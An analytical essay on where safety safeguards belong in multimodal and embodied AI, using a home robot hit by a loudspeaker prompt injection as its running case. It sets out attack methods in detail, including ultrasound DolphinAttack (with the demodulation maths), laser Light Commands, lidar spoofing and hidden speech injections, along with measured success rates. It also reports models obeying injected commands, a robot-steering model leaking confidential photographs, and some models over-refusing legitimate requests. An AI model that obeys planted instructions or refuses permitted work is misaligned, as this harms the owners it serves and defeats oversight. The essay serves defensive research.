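# Which layer of a multimodal AI system should carry the safety burden

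## The five layers and what carrying the burden means

A multimodal AI system takes in several kinds of signal, typically speech, images and text. Many such systems also act on these signals by placing orders, sending messages, steering vehicles or moving robot arms. Researchers call the ones that act physically embodied AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for agents that couple learned perception, reasoning and action in a closed loop with their surroundings, which excludes a factory arm repeating a fixed program. Companies are now building embodied systems for homes. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes 1X's robot NEO, which has touch sensing and force control in its hands, and judges that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

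Builders of multimodal AI systems can put safeguards in five layers, and they disagree about which layer must prevent harm when the others fail.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Example in a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Microphones, cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and other hardware, with the checks made on the physical signal | A microphone that rejects ultrasound |
| Preprocessing | Everything done to the signal before the model reads it | Software that separates overlapping voices |
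| Model | The trained network and the behaviour that training gave it, including refusals | The network that interprets a request and chooses a response |
| Tool permissions | Rules outside the model that decide which software calls it may make, and with which data | A spending cap on a shopping account |
| Action | Checks and limits between a proposed movement and the motors | A cap on the speed and force of the arm |

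Other authors divide the system differently. Feng and colleagues use four layers and call their scheme one decomposition among several. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) has five components: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems. The scheme in the table sorts safeguards by where an engineer can install them, which suits an argument about where to focus effort. Its main drawback is that it has no separate layer for training data and software updates, whereas Feng and colleagues give them one. Poisoned training data therefore counts here as a failure of the model layer.

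### One sentence from a loudspeaker

Suppose a home robot has a microphone, a camera, an arm and an account with an online shop. Its owner asks it to clear the kitchen table. While the owner is speaking, a stranger uses a loudspeaker outside the open window to tell the robot to order five gift cards and then carry the pan from the stove into the hall. The pan is full of hot oil, and a toddler is playing in the hall.

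Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Piggybacking on Perception*. They mixed hostile spoken instructions into a legitimate user's speech and fed the result to eleven models that could call software tools in a test environment. On average, the models followed the hostile instruction in about half of the trials. Selected attacks also worked on a commercial smartphone with a built-in voice agent.

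At the sensor, the sentence is only a pressure wave. Hardware can register its loudness, frequencies and, with several microphones, direction. Some of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested travel on ultrasound, and a microphone built to reject those frequencies would stop them. Ordinary speech at ordinary volume gives a hardware check much less to detect. A push-to-talk button would not help, because the sentence arrives while the owner is talking.

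Preprocessing software can check whether a recording contains a second speaker. The defence that Liu and colleagues propose separates the recording into two tracks, measures whether the quieter voice belongs to a different speaker from the dominant one, and transcribes the quieter track to see whether it contains a usable command. It blocks the input only if all three tests point to an attack. A check like this could discard the whole sentence, including the requests about the gift cards and the pan, without assessing whether either was sensible. But the defence stores no voiceprints, so it would treat a visiting grandmother who calls out a request while the owner is talking much like the stranger.

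Only the model can bring together all the relevant facts: the owner wanted a clear table, nobody had mentioned gift cards, the pan is hot, and a child is in the hall. A well-trained model could decline or ask. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a planning model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But a language model has no built-in way to tell whose words count as orders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that such a model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Training can make the model favour the owner but can't guarantee that it will.

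If the model goes along with the stranger, it issues a call to the shop to buy five gift cards. A permission rule can reject gift cards, cap the total, or hold the order until the owner confirms it on a phone. None of these checks requires knowing who spoke or how persuasive the words were. David C passes on a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger in the street may not use the shopping account, so a model acting on a stranger's words may not use it either. Applying this principle requires knowing that the words came from a stranger. A flat spending cap works without that knowledge, but it doesn't help with the pan.

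The action layer has the opposite coverage. The gift-card order never reaches the motors, so no limit on the motors can affect it. But a controller can slow the arm, or stop it before it reaches a person the camera has detected. Whether that is enough depends on physical conditions that a speed limit does not account for. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that a robot can understand an instruction correctly and still do something physically dangerous, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. They also argue that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another. The stranger's request would be merely odd if the pan were cold and empty, but if it held hot oil, the request would be dangerous even coming from the owner.

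### Designs that remove inspection points

A robot's architecture determines which of these checks its builders can install. The two most important design choices concern speech and movement.

The older way to handle speech is a cascade, in which one program turns sound into text and a language model then processes the text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on attacks against speech models, describes this pipeline as still widely adopted because it is modular and works with existing text models, although it discards acoustic information. In an end-to-end system, a speech encoder turns the sound into numerical vectors, and a projection layer converts those into a form the language model can use without a transcript.

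OpenAI sells both kinds. Its developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends the cascade to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the agent responds. In the single-model design, one network interprets the audio, decides what to do and replies in speech, so there is no intermediate transcript to inspect. In a third product, GPT-Live, a live model holds the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, while the developer's application keeps control of permissions. Even without a transcript to inspect, the developer can still put rules on the tool calls in an end-to-end audio design.

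It is not obvious how much safety a system loses when it gives up the transcript. A text filter could catch the words "gift cards", but a bare transcript leaves out the voice, the echo and the direction, so the stranger's sentence reads exactly like one of the owner's unless an earlier step has labelled the speakers. An audio model keeps that evidence but may not use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four speech models with cascades, and in three of the comparisons both systems used the same language model. In the models whose internal states Billa examined, the literal transcript emerged, and the models needed that text to do their tasks. One of them, Ultravox, behaved much like its matching cascade. When both misjudged the topic of a news item, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. So an end-to-end model often still contains the transcript, but an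 ordinary text filter cannot read it there. The models in that comparison are small or several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of the sound.

For movement, the inspectable design is a planner that calls named robot functions. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella built one for drones in *PEACE* (2026). A language model receives the request, the drone's state and a world model (a current map of the objects around the drone), and produces the whole plan in a single pass. A request to take off to five metres and move forward three becomes takeoff(5) and forward(3). A separate service checks every movement before it reaches the autopilot. It adjusts altitudes to stay within the permitted range and aborts any call that would cross a virtual fence around the take-off point. The check uses only geometry, so an engineer can verify it without knowing anything about the language model. Uysal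 and colleagues ran 108 requests in simulation to see how the system behaves and where it fails, rather than to measure a success rate. They acknowledge that a plan fixed in advance works poorly when objects move after planning.

A vision-language-action model reacts better to a changing scene, because a single network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe its three parts. A visual encoder converts images into vectors, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces commands such as gripper velocities or joint torques. They write the whole as a policy

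$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

which gives the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything observed so far ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, which developers usually set by training the network to imitate recorded demonstrations.

Nothing in that expression corresponds to a named step. A planner might emit a call to carry the pan to the hall, and a rule could forbid carrying anything off a lit stove. The vision-language-action model instead emits a stream of numbers for the joints. A check on those numbers can detect that the arm is moving too fast, but it would need its own perception to detect that the arm is holding hot oil. Uysal and colleagues object that such models leave no inspectable trace of their decisions.

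Hybrids recover part of the loss by putting a planner on top that calls a vision-language-action model for single steps. An outside rule can then be applied to the name of the step, but not to how the arm carries it out. Google DeepMind (2026) has released ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe calls of this kind. In a fully end-to-end robot, outside checks can only be applied to the raw input signal, the motor commands, and any calls to external software such as the shop.

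### Attacks, accidents and how to count them

The stranger's sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in the model's audio, visual or text input. In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes the primary user from a third party, but it calls the third-party case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for attacks by users. It adds that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user. The difference between injections and jailbreaks matters for the model layer because refusal training mostly targets requests that are harmful in themselves, and an order for gift cards is an ordinary request from the wrong person.

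The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that end in the harmful result. For jailbreaks, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a rate of 7.1% across ten open models when a voice spoke a harmful request, and 45.8% for the strongest attack, which varied how the request sounded. For injections, Liu and colleagues found rates from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the smaller model's apparent resistance is probably poor comprehension rather than safety, because with no attack under way it carried out only 42% of ordinary instructions correctly, against 93% for the larger one. The rates also measure what the model tried to do in a test environment, and a real shop with a spending cap might have rejected the order.

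A rate applies only to the attacks used to measure it. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence under test, can succeed where a standard set of attacks fails. Liu and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their voice-separation defence becomes less reliable when the hostile audio resembles the owner's voice.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a safeguard blocks. Liu and colleagues measured it for the same defence with 200 harmless instructions in each of six kinds of background noise. The defence blocked none at a railway station, 3 in a park (1.5%), 28 in a cafeteria (14%) and 70 in a meeting room with several people talking (35%). If a household makes 40 harmless spoken requests a day, or 14,600 a year, the defence would block about 219 a year at the 1.5% rate and 14 a day at the 35% rate. If the household also faces one real attack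 a year, and the defence has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 244 would be real even at the 1.5% rate. After overriding two hundred false alarms, the owner may well override the real one too.

The same harm can happen without an attacker. A television in the next room could produce a similar sentence, or the robot could mishear its owner. Billa found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell from 90% to 80% when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. Engineers traditionally use "safety" for random faults and "security" for deliberate attacks, but Feng and colleagues point out that the consequences are often the same. For example, an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception. The odds differ because accidents happen at a rate that testing can estimate, whereas an attacker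 searches for an input that works and then reuses it. A safeguard that fails on one input in a thousand may therefore be very good against accidents but nearly useless against a patient attacker.

### Three meanings of "burden"

To say that a layer should carry the safety burden can mean that it should get most of the safety budget, that it must prevent harm when the other layers have failed, or that whoever built or runs it has to answer for the harm afterwards. Each of these burdens can fall on a different layer. A manufacturer might spend nine tenths of its safety budget on training the model, rely on a cheap force limiter to keep the robot arm from breaking someone's wrist, and leave the liability with the shop that accepted the order.

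Answering for harm depends largely on records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists audit logs among the basic components of an agent, alongside permissions and runtime safeguards, and gives accountability as one of their purposes. A log of the loudspeaker's sentence and the order that followed might help the owner get a refund, but it would not help the toddler.

The "safety burden" is the harm that a layer has to prevent even when the other layers have failed. One way to test whether a layer can carry it is to assume that everything before that layer has gone wrong and see what still gets through. David C applies this test to tools, assessing the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. NIST likewise suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious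 output. For the robot, a rule that bars gift cards and caps orders at 30 euros limits the worst case to 30 euros of unwanted groceries. Without a rule, the worst case is whatever the account allows. Identifying the layer that must work alone also largely settles how to divide the budget, since that layer needs enough funding to do so and the others can share what is left.

There are five positions on where the safety burden should fall. The first relies on the model. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that no finite set of handwritten rules can cover the real world, so developers have to train safety judgement into the network. The second relies on the sensor and preprocessing to remove hostile signals before the model takes them in. Liu and colleagues argue that a defence written into the prompt comes too late to do more than limited good. The third relies on tool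 permissions. David C argues that fixed rules outside the language model must constrain what it can do, because nobody can make it reliably ignore planted instructions. The fourth relies on limits on physical action. *VLSA* (2025) objects that training usually treats safety as a soft objective, and calls for explicit constraints enforced while the robot moves. The fifth spreads the burden across the system. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that safety belongs in perception, planning, execution and updating.

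## The case for relying on the model's own training

People who would put the safety burden on the model point to safe and dangerous actions that look the same. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models on the instruction to put a metal mug in a microwave and close the door, which creates an electrical hazard. A ceramic mug needs the same grip and path, so a limit on speed or force can't distinguish the two. If the owner says only "warm this up", a text filter can't detect the danger either. Before the arm moves, the model can combine the instruction with the camera image and whatever it learned in training about metal in microwaves.

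Wen and colleagues also argue that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can catch the odd features of a jailbreak but miss a dangerous request stated plainly. Safety instructions added to the prompt tend to help against plain requests but fail against jailbreaks. Both kinds of attack pass through the same internal state of the network just before it chooses an action, which makes that state an attractive place to intervene.

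A model's safety training also carries over to the products built on it. A five-person firm selling a kitchen robot gets the refusals and the caution around children from the company that trained the model, without writing any of it. The firm could instead write rules such as no gift cards, nothing hot near a child, and no metal in the microwave, but it would also have to think of the aerosol can on the radiator and the dog that eats whatever falls on the floor. No such list is ever complete, as *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* argues.

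### How developers train the behaviour

Wen and colleagues name three standard training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects requests, writes the answer it wants for each, and adjusts the network until those answers become likely. The collection has to include harmless requests that sound alarming, or the model learns to refuse too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the model to score well with that second network. Direct preference optimisation drops the second network and works from the comparisons themselves, by minimising

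$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the copy. If the request is to carry hot oil past a toddler, $y_w$ might be a question back to the owner and $y_l$ a plan to carry the pan. The quantity falls as the question becomes more likely, relative to the plan, than it was in the copy. The formula does not force the plan's probability to zero, and a request unlike any in the training set benefits only if the training generalises. This kind of training produces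 a tendency whose strength the developer has to measure.

Refusal training does little about the gift cards, so developers also teach the model to rank its sources. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything the model comes across while working, such as a web page, an email or a sign in a photograph. A training example might hide an instruction in a web page and reward the model for ignoring it and finishing the user's task. In a text system, software labels each passage with its source before the model reads it, and the model can learn the ranking from those labels. But a kitchen microphone records the owner and the stranger together, and the recording would normally reach the model under the user's label. The model must then work out who is speaking before it can apply the ranking.

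In adversarial training, testers or automated attackers search for inputs that still draw unsafe responses from the model. The developer pairs each input with the response it wanted and adds the pairs to the next round of training. This protects against similar attacks, but researchers disagree about how well it protects against someone who designs a new attack to get around the training.

A constitution is a written statement of the principles a model should follow. The developer can have the model criticise and revise its own answers using this text, then train the model on the revisions. Developers also test models against such documents. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports better "constitutional adherence" than in Sonnet 4.6.

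Researchers have written constitutions for robots too, and have generated some automatically. The accompanying tests ask a model whether an action would be acceptable in a described or pictured scene. Google DeepMind built one of these tests, ASIMOV-2.0, from hospital injury records, so its questions cover accidents that no laboratory could stage. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding white paper of the new nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, cites tests of this kind as evidence that some methods developed for chatbots carry over to robots. However, the tests only measure how a model answers questions, and a model may correctly answer that nobody should carry hot oil over a toddler's head but fail to recognise that its gripper is holding a pan of hot oil.

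### Steering a robot model while it runs

Most vision-language-action models have had little training of this sort. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a popular method in which developers take a model that already reads images and text, reassign its least-used tokens to movements, and train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. These recordings rarely show anyone declining a task. The result is visible in Libero-Harm, a set of simulated household tasks to which Wen and colleagues added hazards, such as setting a can of gasoline on a stove that the robot has just turned on. The robot model OpenVLA had an attack success rate of 84.7% on the hazardous instructions and a success rate of 78.6% on ordinary tasks, so it seems to have attempted whatever it was able to do.

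Wen and colleagues object to adding caution through further training because safety data for robots are costly to collect, and the training can make a robot clumsier or fit its model too closely to one machine and one set of rooms. Their alternative, concept steering, edits the network's internal state during use without changing its parameters.

The preparation happens once. A vision-language model lists the objects in the robot's training scenes, such as a bowl, a knife or gasoline. A language model writes robot-style instructions about each object and gives the object a harm weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The researchers feed these instructions to the robot model with matching images and record the vector $h$ from its last decoder layer. For each object, they take the main direction in which these vectors vary. These directions form a dictionary $D$.

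While the robot runs, a program looks for a small set of coefficients $z$ for which $Dz$ comes close to the current $h$. A large coefficient for gasoline means that gasoline figures heavily in what the network is about to act on. The program then adds up the danger:

$$s(h)=\sum_{i} w_i\,|z_i|$$

If the total exceeds a threshold, 0.85 in most of the experiments, the program takes the eight riskiest concepts and cuts each to 40% of its strength. With $z'$ for the reduced coefficients, it rebuilds the state as

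$$\tilde h = Dz' + (h - Dz)$$

The bracketed term restores everything in $h$ that the dictionary does not describe, so the robot can continue the harmless part of its task.

On Libero-Harm, steering cut OpenVLA's attack success rate from 84.7% to 7.8% and lowered ordinary task success by less than three percentage points. A safety prompt cut the attack rate only to 41.2% and lowered task success by eleven points. Steering also worked against two sets of jailbreaks. In the BadRobot tests, the rate for a Llama vision model fell from 73.8% to 6.3%, while in RoboPair another model's rate fell only from 50.3% to 19.5%. In IS-Bench, where hazards arise partway through a household job, the safety prompt made the model refuse so often that its task success dropped from 66.5% to 29.8%. Steering lowered it only to 59.2%.

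These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but they fit poorly with the argument about incomplete lists, because the dictionary is itself a list. Its benefits levelled off at around 128 concepts, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss hazards nobody put in it. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model with no defence had an attack success rate of 73.4% on Libero-Harm. A dictionary built for those tasks reduced the rate to 10.9%, while one carried over from IS-Bench reduced it only to 27.6%.

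The score also adds up concepts one at a time. It has no separate term for whether a pan is moving towards a toddler or away, so it can reflect the difference only if the network's coefficients already do. Steering works on what the network has recognised, and Wen and colleagues leave failures of perception and unstable motor control to other safeguards.

### What the developers have measured

The most detailed published figures on trained resistance are for prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude models. They cover text and screens rather than robots. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among its safety evaluations, along with malicious use of coding agents and of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen.

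TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes the main test, which Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result of a separate browser test. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a coding figure from the system card for Fable 5, which was tested against an adaptive attacker. Two reports on earlier models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an analysis by VentureBeat, provide a baseline.

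| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | TechFeed |
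| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |

Two of these tests included both Opus 4.8 and a newer model, so they allow a useful comparison. The newer model's rate was nearly two thirds lower than Opus 4.8's in one test and four fifths lower in the other. The larger drop across the whole table, from 63% to 2.0%, is less informative because it compares different attacks and different numbers of attempts.

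No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so that limit may not hold for them.

The results for Opus 4.6 matter more for a multimodal system. The same model withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but most attack campaigns succeeded when it worked through a screen. Its learned resistance to planted instructions did not carry over evenly between kinds of input. The newer benchmark includes screen tasks, so Opus 5 has probably closed much of that gap. None of these tests used speech, for which the closest evidence is still Liu and colleagues' experiment with overlapping voices.

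Progress between generations has also been uneven. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Against the models alone, 13.8% of individual attempts succeeded for both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, compared with 8.0% for the larger Opus 4.5. Adding safeguards around the models reduced the rate more than changing the model did, to 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and 1.4% for Opus 4.5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as still a meaningful risk.

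A new model can be less reliable than earlier ones at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious hacking requests far more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones. A firm that chooses Sonnet 5 for its lower price also gets a model that Anthropic rates as less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models.

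Other developers have published less that a buyer could compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave injection scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements without absolute rates. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known one whose attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model has resisted the attacks in other known benchmarks but not this new set.

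Even the strongest claim for Claude depends on more than training. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate of injections is roughly zero. Cherny was describing Opus 5 combined with injection detectors and the automatic permission mode of Anthropic's coding tool.

### The neglected half of robot safety

Another reason to invest in the model, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute, is that researchers have already worked on the safety of the rest of the robot for decades. But nearly all of that work concerns machines with narrow jobs, for which engineers can define safety exactly. For example, a factory robot must not hit a person who enters its workspace. Nobody has a comparable definition for a robot told to "tidy the kitchen", which might leave bleach within a child's reach without touching anyone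 or exceeding any force limit.

The Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building general-purpose robots and their models, and says that dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". It is seeking donations for this work, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap would still be large even if the count were far off. It worries most about a model that passes its evaluations and then does something harmful in a situation nobody tested. It is less worried about ordinary clumsiness. Current robot models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of benchmark tasks, and the Institute expects companies to fix the failures because customers won't buy a robot that keeps dropping plates.

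This is a strong argument for putting more work into the model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the model can carry the safety burden alone, and some of the Institute's own evidence suggests otherwise. The Institute cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave the pictures to the user, though the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The Institute concludes that the restriction depended on the form of the request rather than on the harm. This weakens the claim that one well-trained model protects every product built on it.

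Developers also have less control over models that run in robots. A chatbot usually runs on the developer's servers, where the company can monitor its use and withdraw access. There is good reason to run a robot's model on the robot's own computer, because a slow or broken connection could stop it mid-task. But someone with access to that computer may be able to retrain the model and remove its refusals, so the kitchen-robot firm's customers could undo the training that the firm inherited from the developer.

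Institute researchers examined the internals of vision-language-action models and found that representations of meaning persist after a chatbot is trained to control a robot, and that they play a part in choosing actions. Wen and colleagues' steering depends on the same fact. The finding is encouraging because if a robot model still has a usable concept of gasoline, engineers have something to attach caution to, even if the model's original caution was lost in training.

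### What the position has to prove

Unlike a spending cap, which limits the size of a loss, training changes its probability, and how low that probability must be depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 homes each face one determined attacker a year, who gets 15 attempts, and the robots resist as well as Opus 5 did in the Gray Swan test. Attackers would succeed against about 200 robots a year. If the worst result were a box of unwanted groceries, a company could refund the owners, but no company could accept 200 incidents involving pans of hot oil. For physical harm, the rate has to be several orders of magnitude lower and stay that low after attackers have studied the model for months.

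The case also needs measurements from the settings where robots work. Low rates in a browser are weak evidence of how a model will handle two voices in one recording, or how it will behave after it has been trained to imitate remote-controlled arms. Developers would have to repeat the measurements after the robot training, on the hardware that customers take home. They would also have to publish the false alarm rate alongside the results, because an owner whose robot refuses to hold a bread knife will look for a way to turn off its caution.

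The model's hardest task is handling dangers its developers did not foresee, which supporters of relying on training claim as the main advantage over written rules. A fair test would leave whole classes of hazard out of the training data, stage them in a real kitchen with a stranger's voice coming through the window, and count how often the robot arm acts safely.

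## The case for stopping attacks at the sensor and in preprocessing

However well a model is trained, it has to process a hostile command before it can refuse it. Some engineers would therefore put the safety burden earlier, so that the attack never reaches the model. A microphone that rejects ultrasound works the same way whatever the command is and whichever company's model runs behind it. The five-person firm with the kitchen robot may be unable to retrain its supplier's model, but it chooses the microphones and writes the code that handles their signal. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes simple preprocessing as lightweight and usable without retraining, but only partly protective once an attacker adapts.

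The other argument for this position is that each stage of capture and preprocessing discards part of the signal, and some attacks leave their only trace in the discarded part. The microphone's electronics drop high frequencies, software merges several microphones into one track, and an image program shrinks a photograph to fit the model's input. Training can't enable the model to detect these attacks, because the model never receives the evidence.

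### Attacks that exist only in the signal

The best-known example is DolphinAttack, which Zhang, Yan and colleagues published in 2017. They sent commands to voice assistants on ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Liu and colleagues, who reused the method in their study of overlapping speech, write the signal as

$$s(t) = [1 + m\,x(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is a recorded command, $f_c$ is the frequency of a tone above the range of human hearing, and $m$ sets how strongly the command varies the loudness of that tone. Nothing in $s(t)$ is audible. But no microphone responds in exact proportion to the pressure on it, and its output includes a small term that grows with the square of the input. If $b$ is the size of that term, the microphone adds

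$$b\,s(t)^2=\tfrac{b}{2}\,[1+m\,x(t)]^2\,[1+\cos(4\pi f_c t)]$$

The device then filters out everything above the range of speech, which removes the part with the cosine. Multiplying out the rest leaves, among other terms, $b\,m\,x(t)$, which is the attacker's command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The recording therefore contains a spoken command that nobody in the kitchen heard.

A software filter for ultrasound therefore comes too late, because the command has already moved into the speech band before the signal is digitized. The builder needs a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound, or a circuit that detects the carrier tone before the device filters it out. Software can still search the recording for the slight distortion that squaring leaves, but this is weaker evidence than the carrier tone.

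Light can have the same effect as ultrasound. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at a microphone, which converted the flicker into an electrical signal like that of speech. The attack worked from up to 110 metres away. The natural defence is to compare the signals from a device's microphones, because a voice reaches all of them at nearly the same strength, while a narrow beam hits only one. A wider beam could cover them all, but the command would then reach them at the same instant, whereas a voice from one side of the room reaches some microphones before others. Software that averages the signals before they are compared destroys this evidence.

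Live-speech detectors check for signs that a sound came from a mouth and not a loudspeaker. For example, breath makes brief low-frequency pops in a nearby microphone, and small loudspeakers reproduce the lowest frequencies poorly. Such a detector could stop the recorded sentence played outside the kitchen window, though the pops fade with distance. It would not stop a stranger who leaned in and spoke, and it would lock out an owner who talks through a speech synthesiser.

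For mobile robots, the corresponding problem is a false object. Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An echo from a wall ten metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds, so an attacker who fires a pulse back at the sensor with that delay can make an object appear at that distance. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) lists such spoofing among the established attacks on autonomous vehicles. Once a false object enters the robot's map, it can mislead any later check that uses the map. Comparing lidar and camera data can catch the object before then, because it appears only in the lidar data. To fool both sensors, an attacker would have to fake an echo and an image of the same object in the same place.

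The two sensors also disagree even when there is no attack. Cameras work poorly in the dark, and lidar works poorly with glass. If the robot stops at every disagreement, anyone with a laser can stop it, but if it ignores small disagreements, an attacker can try to cause only small ones. Stopping is usually the better choice in a kitchen, but it may not be on a motorway.

### Speech under the owner's speech

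The loudspeaker outside the window is harder to deal with because its sound is ordinary. Liu and colleagues built 2,160 attack recordings in eight everyday scenarios, hiding instructions under a user's speech in ten different ways. Against a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the average success rate was 69%, ranging from 16% for whispered instructions to 92% for DolphinAttack. The table gives averages over all eleven models for eight of the ten methods, before and after they added their separation defence.

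| Attack | How it hides the instruction | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Carries it on ultrasound | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulse | Distorts it into brief noises | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign | Translates it into another language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High frequency | Shifts it to the edge of hearing or beyond | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | Speaks it in a dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
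| Texture | Makes it resemble background noise | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Speed | Changes the speaking rate | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Whisper | Whispers it | 5.8% | 0.6% |

Across all ten methods, the defence reduced the average success rate from 49% to 14%. Liu and colleagues also report 96% detection accuracy, but only for the attack the defence detected best. The remaining success rates are a better guide for someone buying a robot. A third of the DolphinAttack trials still succeeded, although a microphone that doesn't pick up ultrasound would in principle have stopped them all.

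The defence turns each separated track into a vector that describes the speaker, then measures the angle between the two vectors. A wide angle suggests two people. Quiet speech gives less reliable vectors, so the program adjusts its threshold to the relative loudness of the tracks. Liu and colleagues leave tests of the defence against replayed or cloned copies of the owner's voice to future work, so the 14% figure comes from attacks that were not designed to evade it.

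They also tested the attacks on a real phone. An ultrasonic loudspeaker played commands to a Doubao AI Smartphone while 20 volunteers, who did not know when an attack would come, asked it for the weather and a travel route. The inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration the phone shared its user's live location through a map application and texted the link to the attacker. In a separate test at half a metre, average success over all ten methods fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28% at a right angle. The attacks also disrupt the user's own requests, which gives the user some chance of noticing. The models carried out 76% of legitimate instructions without an attack, but only 25% under attack.

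The main drawback is still false alarms when several people talk at once, since a family dinner probably sounds more like the meeting room than the park. The robot could ask the owner to confirm a suspicious command, which would be less disruptive than blocking it. Or the builder could label the two separated tracks and pass both to the model, giving it the source information that a single kitchen recording lacks.

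### A command hidden in a recording

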